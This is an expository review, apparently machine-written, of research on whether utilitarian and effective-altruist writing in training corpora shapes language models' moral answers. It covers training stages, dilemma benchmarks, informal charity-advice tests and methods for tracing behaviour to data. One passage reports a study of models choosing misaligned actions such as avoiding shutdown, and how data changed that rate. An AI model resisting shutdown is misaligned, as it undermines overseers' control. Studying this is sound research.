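# Do Consequentialist and Effective-Altruist Texts in Pretraining Data Shape Language Models' Moral Judgments?

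## What would it mean for a moral view to come from part of the training data?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge body of existing writing, its training corpus, most of which developers collect from the web. People ask these models moral questions, such as whether to break a promise, which charity to support, or whom a hospital should treat first when it cannot treat everyone. Some of the answers weigh outcomes impartially, much as utilitarian philosophy and effective-altruist websites do, and writing of both kinds is easy to find online. The models may have picked up the outlook from this writing, but testing that requires first clarifying the claim. A model goes through several kinds of training, researchers measure a "moral view" in ways that can disagree, and "comes from" can mean anything from mere presence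 in the corpus to a demonstrated effect on behaviour.

### How developers make a model

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer feeds the model the opening of a document, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Predicting text well also involves predicting what people would say. *The persona selection model*, an explanation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes pretraining as a stage in which a model learns to simulate the real and fictional characters that appear in text. On that account, an essay defending utilitarianism could teach a model how a utilitarian writes without making it answer as one.

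*Midtraining* continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of selected or synthetic text. The term has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working one. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines imitation of example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and rewards make good ones more likely.

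The stages differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model family used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for the family's post-training, under 1% of the total. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, so even the Olmo 3 base model has trained on some assistant-style text.

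A text's share of the training tokens is a poor guide to its influence on a model's answers, because post-training comes last and acts directly on those answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong even though their internal states contained the information. Whether the same happens with moral questions is unknown. If it does, a model might learn a moral distinction from pretraining text, and post-training might determine whether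 its answers use that distinction.

### The moral theories, and where effective altruism fits

*Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. *Utilitarianism* is the version that counts everyone's welfare equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone, than any other act available to the agent. A classic utilitarian can think it wrong to break a promise, but only because of the harm that follows.

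*Deontology* is the view that duties or rights require or forbid some acts even when doing otherwise would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses a familiar case in which a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the decision has no other consequences, a straightforward consequentialist has to approve of killing the healthy patient. A deontologist can say that no number of rescued patients would justify the killing.

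Researchers often test models with dilemmas like this, but the dilemmas don't separate the theories cleanly. Many deontologists accept that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, because the bystander only redirects an existing threat. A model's choice to turn the trolley is therefore compatible with either theory. Refusing to kill the healthy patient doesn't prove a model deontological either, because some consequentialists assess general rules instead of single acts and can defend a rule against surgeons killing their patients.

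*Effective altruism* is a movement and a body of writing about how to do the most good. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the findings. The definition tentatively treats the good as wellbeing and counts everyone's wellbeing equally. MacAskill argues that this differs from utilitarianism because it makes no claim about how much anyone must sacrifice, does not permit doing good by any means whatever, and leaves room for goods other than total wellbeing. Still, in a 2017 survey of the movement, which anyone could choose to answer, 52.8% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and 3.9% towards deontology.

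The distinction between effective altruism and consequentialism matters when tracing a model's moral views to its training data. A model that recommends paying for malaria nets may have learned from effective-altruist writing on charities without giving consequentialist answers to any moral dilemma, since a deontologist who has decided to give money away can also want it to save many lives. A developer who removed effective-altruist websites from a corpus would remove charity evaluations as well as moral philosophy.

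### What counts as a model's moral disposition

A *moral disposition* here means a stable tendency in a model's verdicts or reasons across many moral questions and wordings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the judgments of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes to a story but shifted a great deal when the point of view changed.

Researchers look for such a tendency in the model's verdicts, in the reasons that accompany them, and in the probabilities the model assigns to moral text (for instance, whether "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is the more likely next word). A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

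A model's moral verdicts and its stated reasons can change independently. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five frontier models 100 scenarios, with step-by-step reasoning on and then off or nearly off, and had each model label its ethical framework from six options. Switching reasoning on changed the verdict in 1 to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the label in 9 to 19%. Part of this difference may be noise, because when Madur repeated a question three times under the same settings, the label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on at most 7. Labels this unstable are weak evidence of a model's ethics, and even weaker evidence of where those ethics came from.

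The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it gives them before or after choosing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with failed brakes and sorted the models' stated rationales into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types. Deontological rationales predominated when models reasoned before choosing, and consequentialist ones predominated when they chose first and explained afterwards. The sorting is open to dispute, since it counts "save the strong" as consequentialist and "save the vulnerable" as deontological, but the same scheme covered both conditions, so it is unlikely to account for the shift.

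The probabilities a model assigns to moral statements can give different results from its direct answers. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, scored 20 models in two ways on moral topics from two international opinion surveys. One score compared the probabilities of opposed phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and the other was a rating the model gave after brief reasoning. The direct rating tracked the human survey answers better in every model. For Llama-3.3-70B on one of the surveys, the correlation was 0.59 by probability and 0.88 by direct rating. Only the direct rating came with reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about a corpus experiment that reports only one of these scores, because cutting utilitarian essays from a corpus might make utilitarian sentences less probable without changing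 any of the model's verdicts.

### Four meanings of "source"

Suppose a model generates the claim that distance makes no difference to the duty to help a stranger, and its corpus contains an essay arguing for that claim. The essay is a source in a thin sense because it was present in the corpus and the model could have learned from it. In that sense, the model could also have learned from every essay in the corpus that argues the opposite.

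A closer link exists if the essay *matches* the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a system that takes a model's answer and finds passages in the full training data that agree with it word for word. They warn against reading a causal effect into the retrieved documents. A match can also attach to the wrong part of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied this tracing to moral questions, 86% of the copied tokens lay in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. (A decision takes few words, so a low share is partly what one would expect.)

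The other two meanings are causal. The essay may be a source because *removing* it from the corpus and retraining would change the behaviour, or because *adding* it to a corpus would produce the behaviour. These are different experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained models on corpora with different amounts of writing about AI and measured how often each chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate from a baseline of 45% to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 1% of the tokens, lowered it to 9%. The 14-point drop from filtering is evidence that the existing text contributed to the original behaviour. The 36-point drop shows that adding the new documents can change the behaviour, but it isn't evidence about what caused the original 45% rate.

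Removing part of the training data seems the natural way to test whether a moral view the model already has came from that part, but the test has a serious weakness when the model can learn the same thing from several parts of the corpus.

### Why overlapping sources defeat one-at-a-time tests

This example uses two *corpus slices*, which are defined parts of the training text. Slice A is a collection of moral-philosophy articles, and slice B is an effective-altruist forum. A developer trains four models and measures how often each gives the consequentialist verdict on a set of dilemmas. All the figures are invented.

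| Training text | Consequentialist verdicts (invented) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | – |
| Everything except A | 59% | −1 point |
| Everything except B | 59% | −1 point |
| Everything except A and B | 50% | −10 points |

A researcher who trained only the first three models would report that removing either slice lowers the rate by one point, and would probably infer that removing both lowers it by two. Removing both actually lowers it by ten. The other eight points can't be attributed to either slice alone, because each can largely substitute for the other. If only the articles are removed, the model can still learn nearly all of the same lesson from the forum. The researcher might even report no effect, because a measured rate of 60% on 1,000 independent dilemmas has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the drop from removing either slice.

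In the same example, removing A and adding it can give opposite impressions of its influence. Deleting A from the full corpus lowers the rate by one point, while adding A to a corpus that lacks both slices raises it by nine, from 50% to 59%. A's effect therefore depends on what else is in the corpus. Averaging the two figures credits each slice with five points, so that the shares add up to ten, a division known in game theory as the Shapley value. That may be a fair way to split the credit, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of deleting A from the full corpus would expect a drop of five points instead of one.

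Training a model on every combination of slices would answer the question, but the number of combinations doubles with each added slice, so ten slices give 1,024. Tice and colleagues put one of their training runs at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for their own costs, 1,024 such runs would cost about $41 million, even though the models are of modest size.

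This kind of redundancy causes trouble in experiments. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on long documents that state a fact more than once. For 41 to 56% of the questions a model had initially answered correctly, the answer stayed right when the researchers hid one designated passage but went wrong when they hid every copy. The copies were in the prompt, not the training data, so the result is only an analogy. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied training data directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a model on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods, which score training documents by their estimated contribution to an answer, could find the documents responsible. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each fact had fifty differently worded documents. Keyword search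 did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names, which moral ideas seldom have. The idea that five deaths are worse than one, for example, can appear in a philosophy lecture, a triage manual and a film review that share hardly any words.

### Why outsiders struggle to test it

All of these tests except simple questioning require access to the training corpus, which the leading laboratories do not publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. It also reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the fall overstates any change in behaviour because the index added companies and made several indicators stricter that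 year.

Some closed models' probabilities are also unavailable. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) read the answer distributions of its other models directly, but had to estimate those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from 20 sampled responses per question. Twenty responses can reveal a strong preference, but not a shift of one or two percentage points on a single dilemma.

Many developers of downloadable models release the finished weights but not the training text. Work on the origin of moral views therefore relies on the few *fully open* families, such as Olmo, Apertus and Marin, whose developers also publish the data. The Olmo 3 release includes the exact pretraining mix and the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can search the text, follow a behaviour from stage to stage or, with enough computing power, retrain on an altered corpus. It is uncertain how far results from these models apply to the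 largest commercial systems, partly because moral reasoning changes with capability. Samway and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general-knowledge test gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups in a dilemma differed in size, and more deontological reasons when the groups were equal.

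## Do models lean towards consequentialist or effective-altruist answers, and what could explain it?

Several leading models give effective-altruist answers to broad questions about charity and careers, though the evidence is informal. On 9 May 2026 Philip Trammell, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, put two questions to ten configurations of seven models, some of which were the same model allowed different amounts of thinking time. The results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026). The first question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The second asked which jobs are morally best and told the model to pick an answer even though people disagree. Without that instruction, the models mostly gave non-committal replies.

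Trammell scored each answer from 0 to 3. Answers scored 3 if they endorsed effective altruism by name as the right framework, and 2 if they favoured doing the most good in a roughly utilitarian sense without using the name. They scored 1 if they only approvingly cited a framework or organisation associated with the movement, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell. On the money question, two answers scored 3, three scored 2, two scored 1 and three scored 0. The career answers scored higher, with two 3s, five 2s, three 1s and no 0s.

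The models' choices of cause followed the same pattern. Eight of the ten ranked effective global health charities first as a use of money, and even the three answers that scored 0 ranked them first or second. Seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second among jobs, counting ties. Animal welfare, another cause effective altruists favour, appeared in three money answers and only one career answer. A simpler explanation for the career result may be that models favour AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models' advice shows this bias, which might lead a model to recommend work on AI risk just because it concerns AI.

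Trammell saw no stronger tendency in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini, and inferred that the tendency probably doesn't come from deliberate effort by developers who sympathise with effective altruism. Trammell suggests that effective altruists' answers to very broad moral questions have become a sort of common sense, and doubts that models trained on text from twenty years ago, when the best-known guides to giving were quite different, would answer in the same way.

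### How much depends on the question

Five days later Trammell added a warning that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than he or she had assumed in the post. The warning was partly a response to a test by Trammell's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities. She asked the free versions of three models what they would do with some money to give away, and the answers scored 2 for Claude, 1 for ChatGPT and 0 for Gemini. Trammell attributed most of the difference from the original test to the free version of ChatGPT, since that test had used only versions that think for longer. But changing "where would you give it" to "what would you do with it" also seemed to make the answers less effective-altruist.

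Information about the person asking may also have influenced the models' answers. Trammell used private chats but was in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a commenter pointed out that Claude receives a user's saved preferences even in a private chat. The same commenter repeated the money question through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models outside their own apps, and got the same pattern, so saved preferences are an unlikely cause. Subtler cues could still have played a role, since another commenter had seen models infer who was writing and adjust their answers to please that person.

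A more basic objection is that people seldom ask where money should go without mentioning a cause, a place or a personal reason. One commenter guessed that much, perhaps most, of the good online writing that does address the question in this form is already close to effective altruism. A model that gave the most common answer would then look like an effective altruist. The commenter tried a more ordinary prompt on Gemini, in which a parent has just taken a child to hospital and wants to help families with fewer options. A couple of attempts produced nothing resembling effective altruism. Trammell replied that the original question didn't demand impartiality, because a model could have named a cause connected with AI or one its owners care about. Both points can be true, since the question allows answers that aren't impartial, but the people who write about it at length rarely give them.

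Religious wording weakened the pattern but did not remove it. When a commenter asked about Jewish and Muslim giving, the answers usually included about one effective-altruist paragraph out of five or six.

Models also give uneven answers to ordinary donors' questions. *Answer Engine Optimisation: What Do LLMs Believe About Impact?* (2026) describes a one-hour exercise from January 2026 that scored ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok from 1 to 5 on how well their answers matched evidence-based charity recommendations. The average was 4.3 for a question about the best charities in the world, 2.2 for the best non-profits in Africa and 1.3 for how to help animals. Answers to the last question focused on pets and wildlife and hardly mentioned farmed animals. When challenged, all three models could describe the scale of the problem on farms, so they had the information but left it out of their first answers.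 Tests of this kind have a weakness, because a model that can search the web may repeat effective-altruist writing that was not in its training data. In this exercise, ChatGPT took much of one answer from a single website.

Another commenter put the money question to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested funds from GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and EA Funds, and Qwen and Kimi gave similar answers, perhaps slightly less extreme. The questions were in English, and nobody in the thread reported trying them in Chinese. The answers might differ in Chinese, since the six-language study *One Model, Many Morals* found that a model's moral judgments can change with the language. Another commenter briefly tried French and Spanish with ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the language made little difference, but the answers varied a good deal from one attempt to the next.

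It is also unclear how closely models' actions match such answers. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that five models gave donation advice in line with their separately measured preferences. But those preferences had no significant effect on performance in agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps by itself.

### Helping impartially and harming for the greater good

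Advice to pay for malaria nets reflects only one part of utilitarianism. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychology questionnaire, separates *impartial beneficence* (equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when that requires personal sacrifice) from *instrumental harm* (willingness to hurt some people to help a larger number). People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models, using six versions of the instructions and repeating each ten times.

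Ten of the models endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than lay people did, and nine rejected instrumental harm significantly more. Google's small Gemma model averaged 6.1 on beneficence and 2.4 on harm, against 3.7 and 3.3 for lay people. This combination doesn't match the scores of philosophers from any school, but it looks like effective altruism as MacAskill defines it, which is impartial but doesn't allow every means. The larger models fit this description less well. GPT-4 was level with lay people on beneficence, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were significantly below them. All of these models are much older than the ones Trammell tested, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

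Findings on instrumental harm appear to conflict. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes models as generally rationalist, consequentialist and harm-avoidant. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas and found that nine put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. Their scoring may exaggerate this, because it counts refusals and unreadable answers as choices to do nothing, which usually avoids direct harm. But Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found something similar with a different method. In 302 dilemmas that each set a good outcome against a rule such as "do not kill", 19 of 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and most companies' newer models leaned further that way than their older ones.

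How the harm comes about explains much of the disagreement. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) compares the trolley problem with the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save the five people on the track is to push someone into the trolley's path. Four OpenAI models answered each question 100 times in several wordings. The original wording named the dilemma and asked "Should I...?" One variant described the scene in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible.

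| Utilitarian answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley, original wording | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Turn the trolley, scene described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Turn the trolley, "permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Push the person, original wording | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Push the person, scene described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Push the person, "permissible?" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

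GPT-4o's 14% is low mostly because 69% of its replies to that wording were refusals or gave no clear answer. The figure was also unstable, since the same version of the model had given the utilitarian answer to the same words 30% of the time nine days earlier. On the clearer wordings, all four models chose to turn the trolley almost every time, but many deontologists would too. Pushing someone is the better test of support for instrumental harm, and most of the rates for pushing are low. GPT-4o-mini's 92% is hard to interpret because, on the trolley problem, that model kept answering yes even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no.

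Models that keep to a rule by default still respond to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote their dilemmas to spell out the good that breaking the rule would do, describe the suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Each change made models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions and responded most to emotional and relational details. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, personal relationships had the largest effect (12 points) and consequences the smallest (8 points).

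Other work also finds that personal ties count for less with models than with people. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. Compared with US adults, the models were more lenient about disloyalty and more severe about cruelty, unfairness and threats to liberty. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) suggests that models may recognise that relationships create obligations without reflecting this in their own moral judgments. An impartial outlook would produce both results, but there are other possible explanations. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty scenes may often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly.

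A model's verdicts and its stated reasons can move in opposite directions. In the self-driving-car dilemmas of Samway and colleagues, the share of consequentialist reasons exceeded the share of deontological ones by 23 percentage points when models explained a choice afterwards, but by only 5 points when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues call the reasoning given before a choice mainly deontological, but averaged over all the models it was close to even. Yet reasoning first made the verdicts more consequentialist. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the average rose from 0.64 to 0.79. Someone looking for the source of a model's "consequentialism" therefore has to decide whether to trace its verdicts or its reasons.

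### Five explanations

Models often recommend cost-effective help for distant strangers. They will redirect a threat to save more people, but they usually won't attack someone for the same benefit. This pattern is narrower than a general utilitarian outlook, and it has at least five possible explanations, several of which could be true together.

| Possible source | An observation that would favour it |
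|---|---|
| Specialist moral writing | Retraining without philosophy and effective-altruist sites, followed by the same post-training, makes the answers much rarer |
| Ordinary text spread across the corpus | The answers survive that removal and fade only when everyday writing about helping and harming goes too |
| Post-training | The base model lacks the pattern, but the assistant built from it has it |
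| Prompts that call up a small literature | The pattern disappears when the same choice comes up in everyday language |
| General reasoning ability | Among models with the same training text, the more able ones show the pattern more strongly |

Vocabulary is the main clue that specialist writing influences models' answers. Models name GiveWell and effective altruism unprompted, and seven of the career answers in Trammell's test listed "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. These terms must have appeared in the training data, but models could have learned them just as well from a newspaper article attacking effective altruism as from an essay defending it.

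Models could also learn to compare how much good different choices would do from ordinary text that doesn't use consequentialist or effective-altruist terms, such as reports on vaccination campaigns, guides to disaster relief and arguments about hospital budgets. In Trammell's test, GPT-5.4's answer about money ranked effective global health charities second but had no visible link to effective altruism. This is consistent with learning from ordinary text, but the model could also have learned the idea from effective altruists and put it in plain words.

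Samway and colleagues provide direct evidence that post-training changes moral answers. They compared four models before and after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The three larger models shifted towards deontological reasons, while the smallest shifted towards consequentialist ones. Olmo 2 13B, for instance, went from favouring consequentialist reasons by 4 points to favouring deontological ones by 10. All four models also became more likely to save the larger group. Post-training is a particularly plausible source of the reluctance to harm. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) hypothesized that safety protocols would make models especially sensitive to direct, active harm.

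Post-training might also encourage kind answers in general, including generous charity advice. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' answers shift towards what is socially approved, safe and harmless. A test that counted every generous answer as effective-altruist could not distinguish this wider tendency from a view about how to compare charities.

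The informal tests give the most support to the idea that some prompts call up a small literature. In those tests, the pattern weakened or vanished when the question was about a parent's day at the hospital, non-profits in Africa or helping animals. Training text has a role in this explanation too, but it taught models what people tend to write in reply to a certain kind of question, and the models wouldn't necessarily apply the same priorities elsewhere. A pattern that appears only under one kind of wording isn't a moral disposition in the sense used here.

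Results conflict on whether reasoning ability matters. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl suggested in 2025 that better reasoning might make models more utilitarian, after OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Himmelreich tested the idea and found no support for it on the trolley problem, where GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, gave the utilitarian answer every time in three of the four wordings. The footbridge results partly supported it, since the reasoning models were generally more likely to choose pushing. Samway and colleagues also found that six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their closest ordinary counterparts, but Sauter and Schirmer saw only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on. Marraffini and colleagues found the opposite trend for impartial beneficence, which larger models tended to endorse less. Reasoning may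 lead models to favour saving more lives in a dilemma, but these results give little evidence that it also leads them to favour effective charities.

### Do similar answers across companies rule out the developers?

Trammell's scores support the observation behind the inference. Across both questions, Claude and Gemini configurations had the same average score of 1.8, ChatGPT's averaged 1.5 and the single Grok configuration averaged 1.0. If Anthropic alone had trained its models towards effective altruism, Claude should have stood out. But the test used only two questions and three configurations each of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, so it could easily miss a modest difference. Kirgis did find that models' moral ratings clustered by company. Differences in post-training would produce this pattern, but the study couldn't identify which stage of training was responsible.

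More importantly, the similarity between companies' models doesn't favour pretraining over post-training as the explanation, because the companies share post-training methods as well as text. Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and evaluators at several companies could reward a well-argued case for malaria nets over a vague reply about giving from the heart, without anyone intending to promote effective altruism. Trammell's comparison makes a deliberate effort at one company less likely, but it can't separate the effect of shared text from that of a shared idea of a good answer.

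Models may also pick up moral tendencies through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on answers written by another. The closest evidence comes from two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. On Samway and colleagues' scale for saving the larger group, the smaller Llama's score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 and the larger one's from 0.74 to 0.99. R1 itself scored 0.96. The Llamas may have picked up R1's way of reasoning more than its moral outlook, since a Qwen reasoning model showed a similar rise over its ordinary counterpart, from 0.77 to 0.93.

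Distillation would also weaken the evidence from Chinese models. If DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi were trained partly on text that ChatGPT or Claude wrote, their charity recommendations could come from the American models' post-training. Their agreement with those models would then be weak evidence for a shared source in pretraining.

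## What can searching the corpus show?

Searching the training text is the quickest way to look for the source of a model's moral view, because it requires no new training. With an open corpus, a researcher can measure how much of the text comes from effective-altruist websites or philosophy papers. They can also use *text tracing*, as OLMoTrace does, to find passages that match a model's answers word for word. Both results are easy to misread, partly because developers heavily clean and reweight a corpus before training a model on it.

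### Three ways to count

Web corpora usually record where each page came from, so the simplest method is to add up the text from a list of websites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that Google's patent site supplied more tokens than any other site to C4, a cleaned English web corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,183 addresses of news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, and extracted every matching page from FineWeb, an open corpus of filtered web crawls. State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013, 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Researchers could use a list of effective-altruist sites to measure their share in the same way.

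Searching by a list of sites misses essays that effective altruists publish in newspapers or on personal blogs, and it includes everything on a listed site, whatever the subject. LessWrong, for example, is a forum about reasoning and AI where many effective altruists write. In *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of the site, 2,095 of the 45,933 posts are event announcements.

Searching for phrases finds relevant writing anywhere in a corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes using a search engine called infini-gram to count set phrases in two open corpora, the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion). The search distinguishes upper from lower case and straight from curly apostrophes, so a full count has to add up the variants. Counts also have to be adjusted for corpus size, since ten thousand hits for "effective altruism" would be 26 per billion tokens in the Pile but fewer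 than 4 per billion in Dolma. Dolma v1.7 only approximates the text that the OLMo 2 models trained on, so it may not be quite the right corpus to search when studying those models.

The larger problem is that a phrase count doesn't measure what the writer means or believes. Someone mocking effective altruism uses the name as often as someone defending it, and people who describe a chair as utilitarian aren't discussing ethics. The same problem affects post-training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* also counted phrases in both the preferred and the rejected answers in a set of pairs, so the count showed that the phrases were present but not whether training encouraged or discouraged them.

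A trained classifier can take the writer's position into account. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They labelled random samples from six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. The sample from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, contained about 474,000 documents, of which 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the other five datasets, by factors of 1.66 to 6.28. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier recognised only 59% of left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones.

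Random sampling works much less well for rare kinds of documents. If one document in 20,000 came from effective-altruist sites, the Dolma 3 sample would contain about 24 of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated document in a thousand would add more than 470 false hits. A better approach for effective-altruist writing would be to find candidates by web address and phrase first, then use a classifier to separate supporters from critics.

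### What a correlation with the corpus can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models trained on them. For each of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration, they subtracted the number of documents opposing the policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total. To measure the models' positions, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and presented each one to a model 2,160 times in many wordings. Across seven pairings of a model with a training dataset, the average correlation between the corpus scores and the models' positions was 0.88.

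These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that models take their politics from their training data. Each rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their positions. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus can't be lower than about 0.77, even if the model never trained on it. Ceron and colleagues accordingly describe their result as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the models. A similar study of consequentialist writing would face the same difficulty if the share of such writing varied little between corpora.

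### How cleaning changes a slice's weight

A website's share of a raw crawl can be very different from its share of the training data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered out 84.6% of these for spam, very short length, non-English text and similar problems. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages then reduced the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents.

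After duplicates are removed, counting documents by web address can miss some of the relevant texts. When several sites carried nearly the same document, the Olmo 3 pipeline kept the most recently crawled copy. LessWrong posts also appear on a mirror site, GreaterWrong, so some of the surviving copies may carry the mirror's address. The pipeline also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each. If a hundred pages quoted the same long passage from a famous essay on helping distant strangers, the quotation might therefore survive on only one or a few of them, though paraphrases of the same argument would all survive.

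Other corpora keep more repetition. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in it, but removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave only 58 million. A model trained on all of FineWeb would therefore see an average article from these outlets about twice.

Quality filters also change the balance of subjects. In the web corpus analysed in *Organize the Web* (2025), politics made up 7.9% of the text. One common quality filter raised that share to 12.4% and another to 8.5%. The second filter also cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%, while the first raised it slightly. Moral philosophy could gain or lose in the same way. The Olmo 3 filter was trained partly on chatbot conversations and posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, as examples of good text. This might favour clear explanatory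 essays, but testing that would require a count before and after filtering.

Finally, developers repeat some text on purpose. Olmo 3's pool of mathematical web pages held 34.1 billion tokens but supplied 152 billion tokens of the final mix, so its text appeared about 4.5 times on average. General web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix. An average token in the mathematical pool therefore received about eight times as much weight as one in the web pool. To measure a slice's weight, researchers have to count its tokens in the final mix, including repeats.

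### How much philosophy and effective-altruist writing is there?

The best measured figure is for philosophy. The Pile, a corpus released by the research group EleutherAI, includes open-access papers from the PhilPapers database. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report in *The Pile* that these papers take up 2.38 of the corpus's 825 gibibytes, or 0.29%. Each pass through the corpus includes them twice, which raises their share to 0.38%. Based on the average document length, there are about 34,000 papers, and at the Pile's average rate of tokens per byte they contain roughly 750 million tokens. They cover philosophy in general, so consequentialist ethics is only part of the collection. The Pile is also small by current standards. The same papers, included once, would be about 0.013% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

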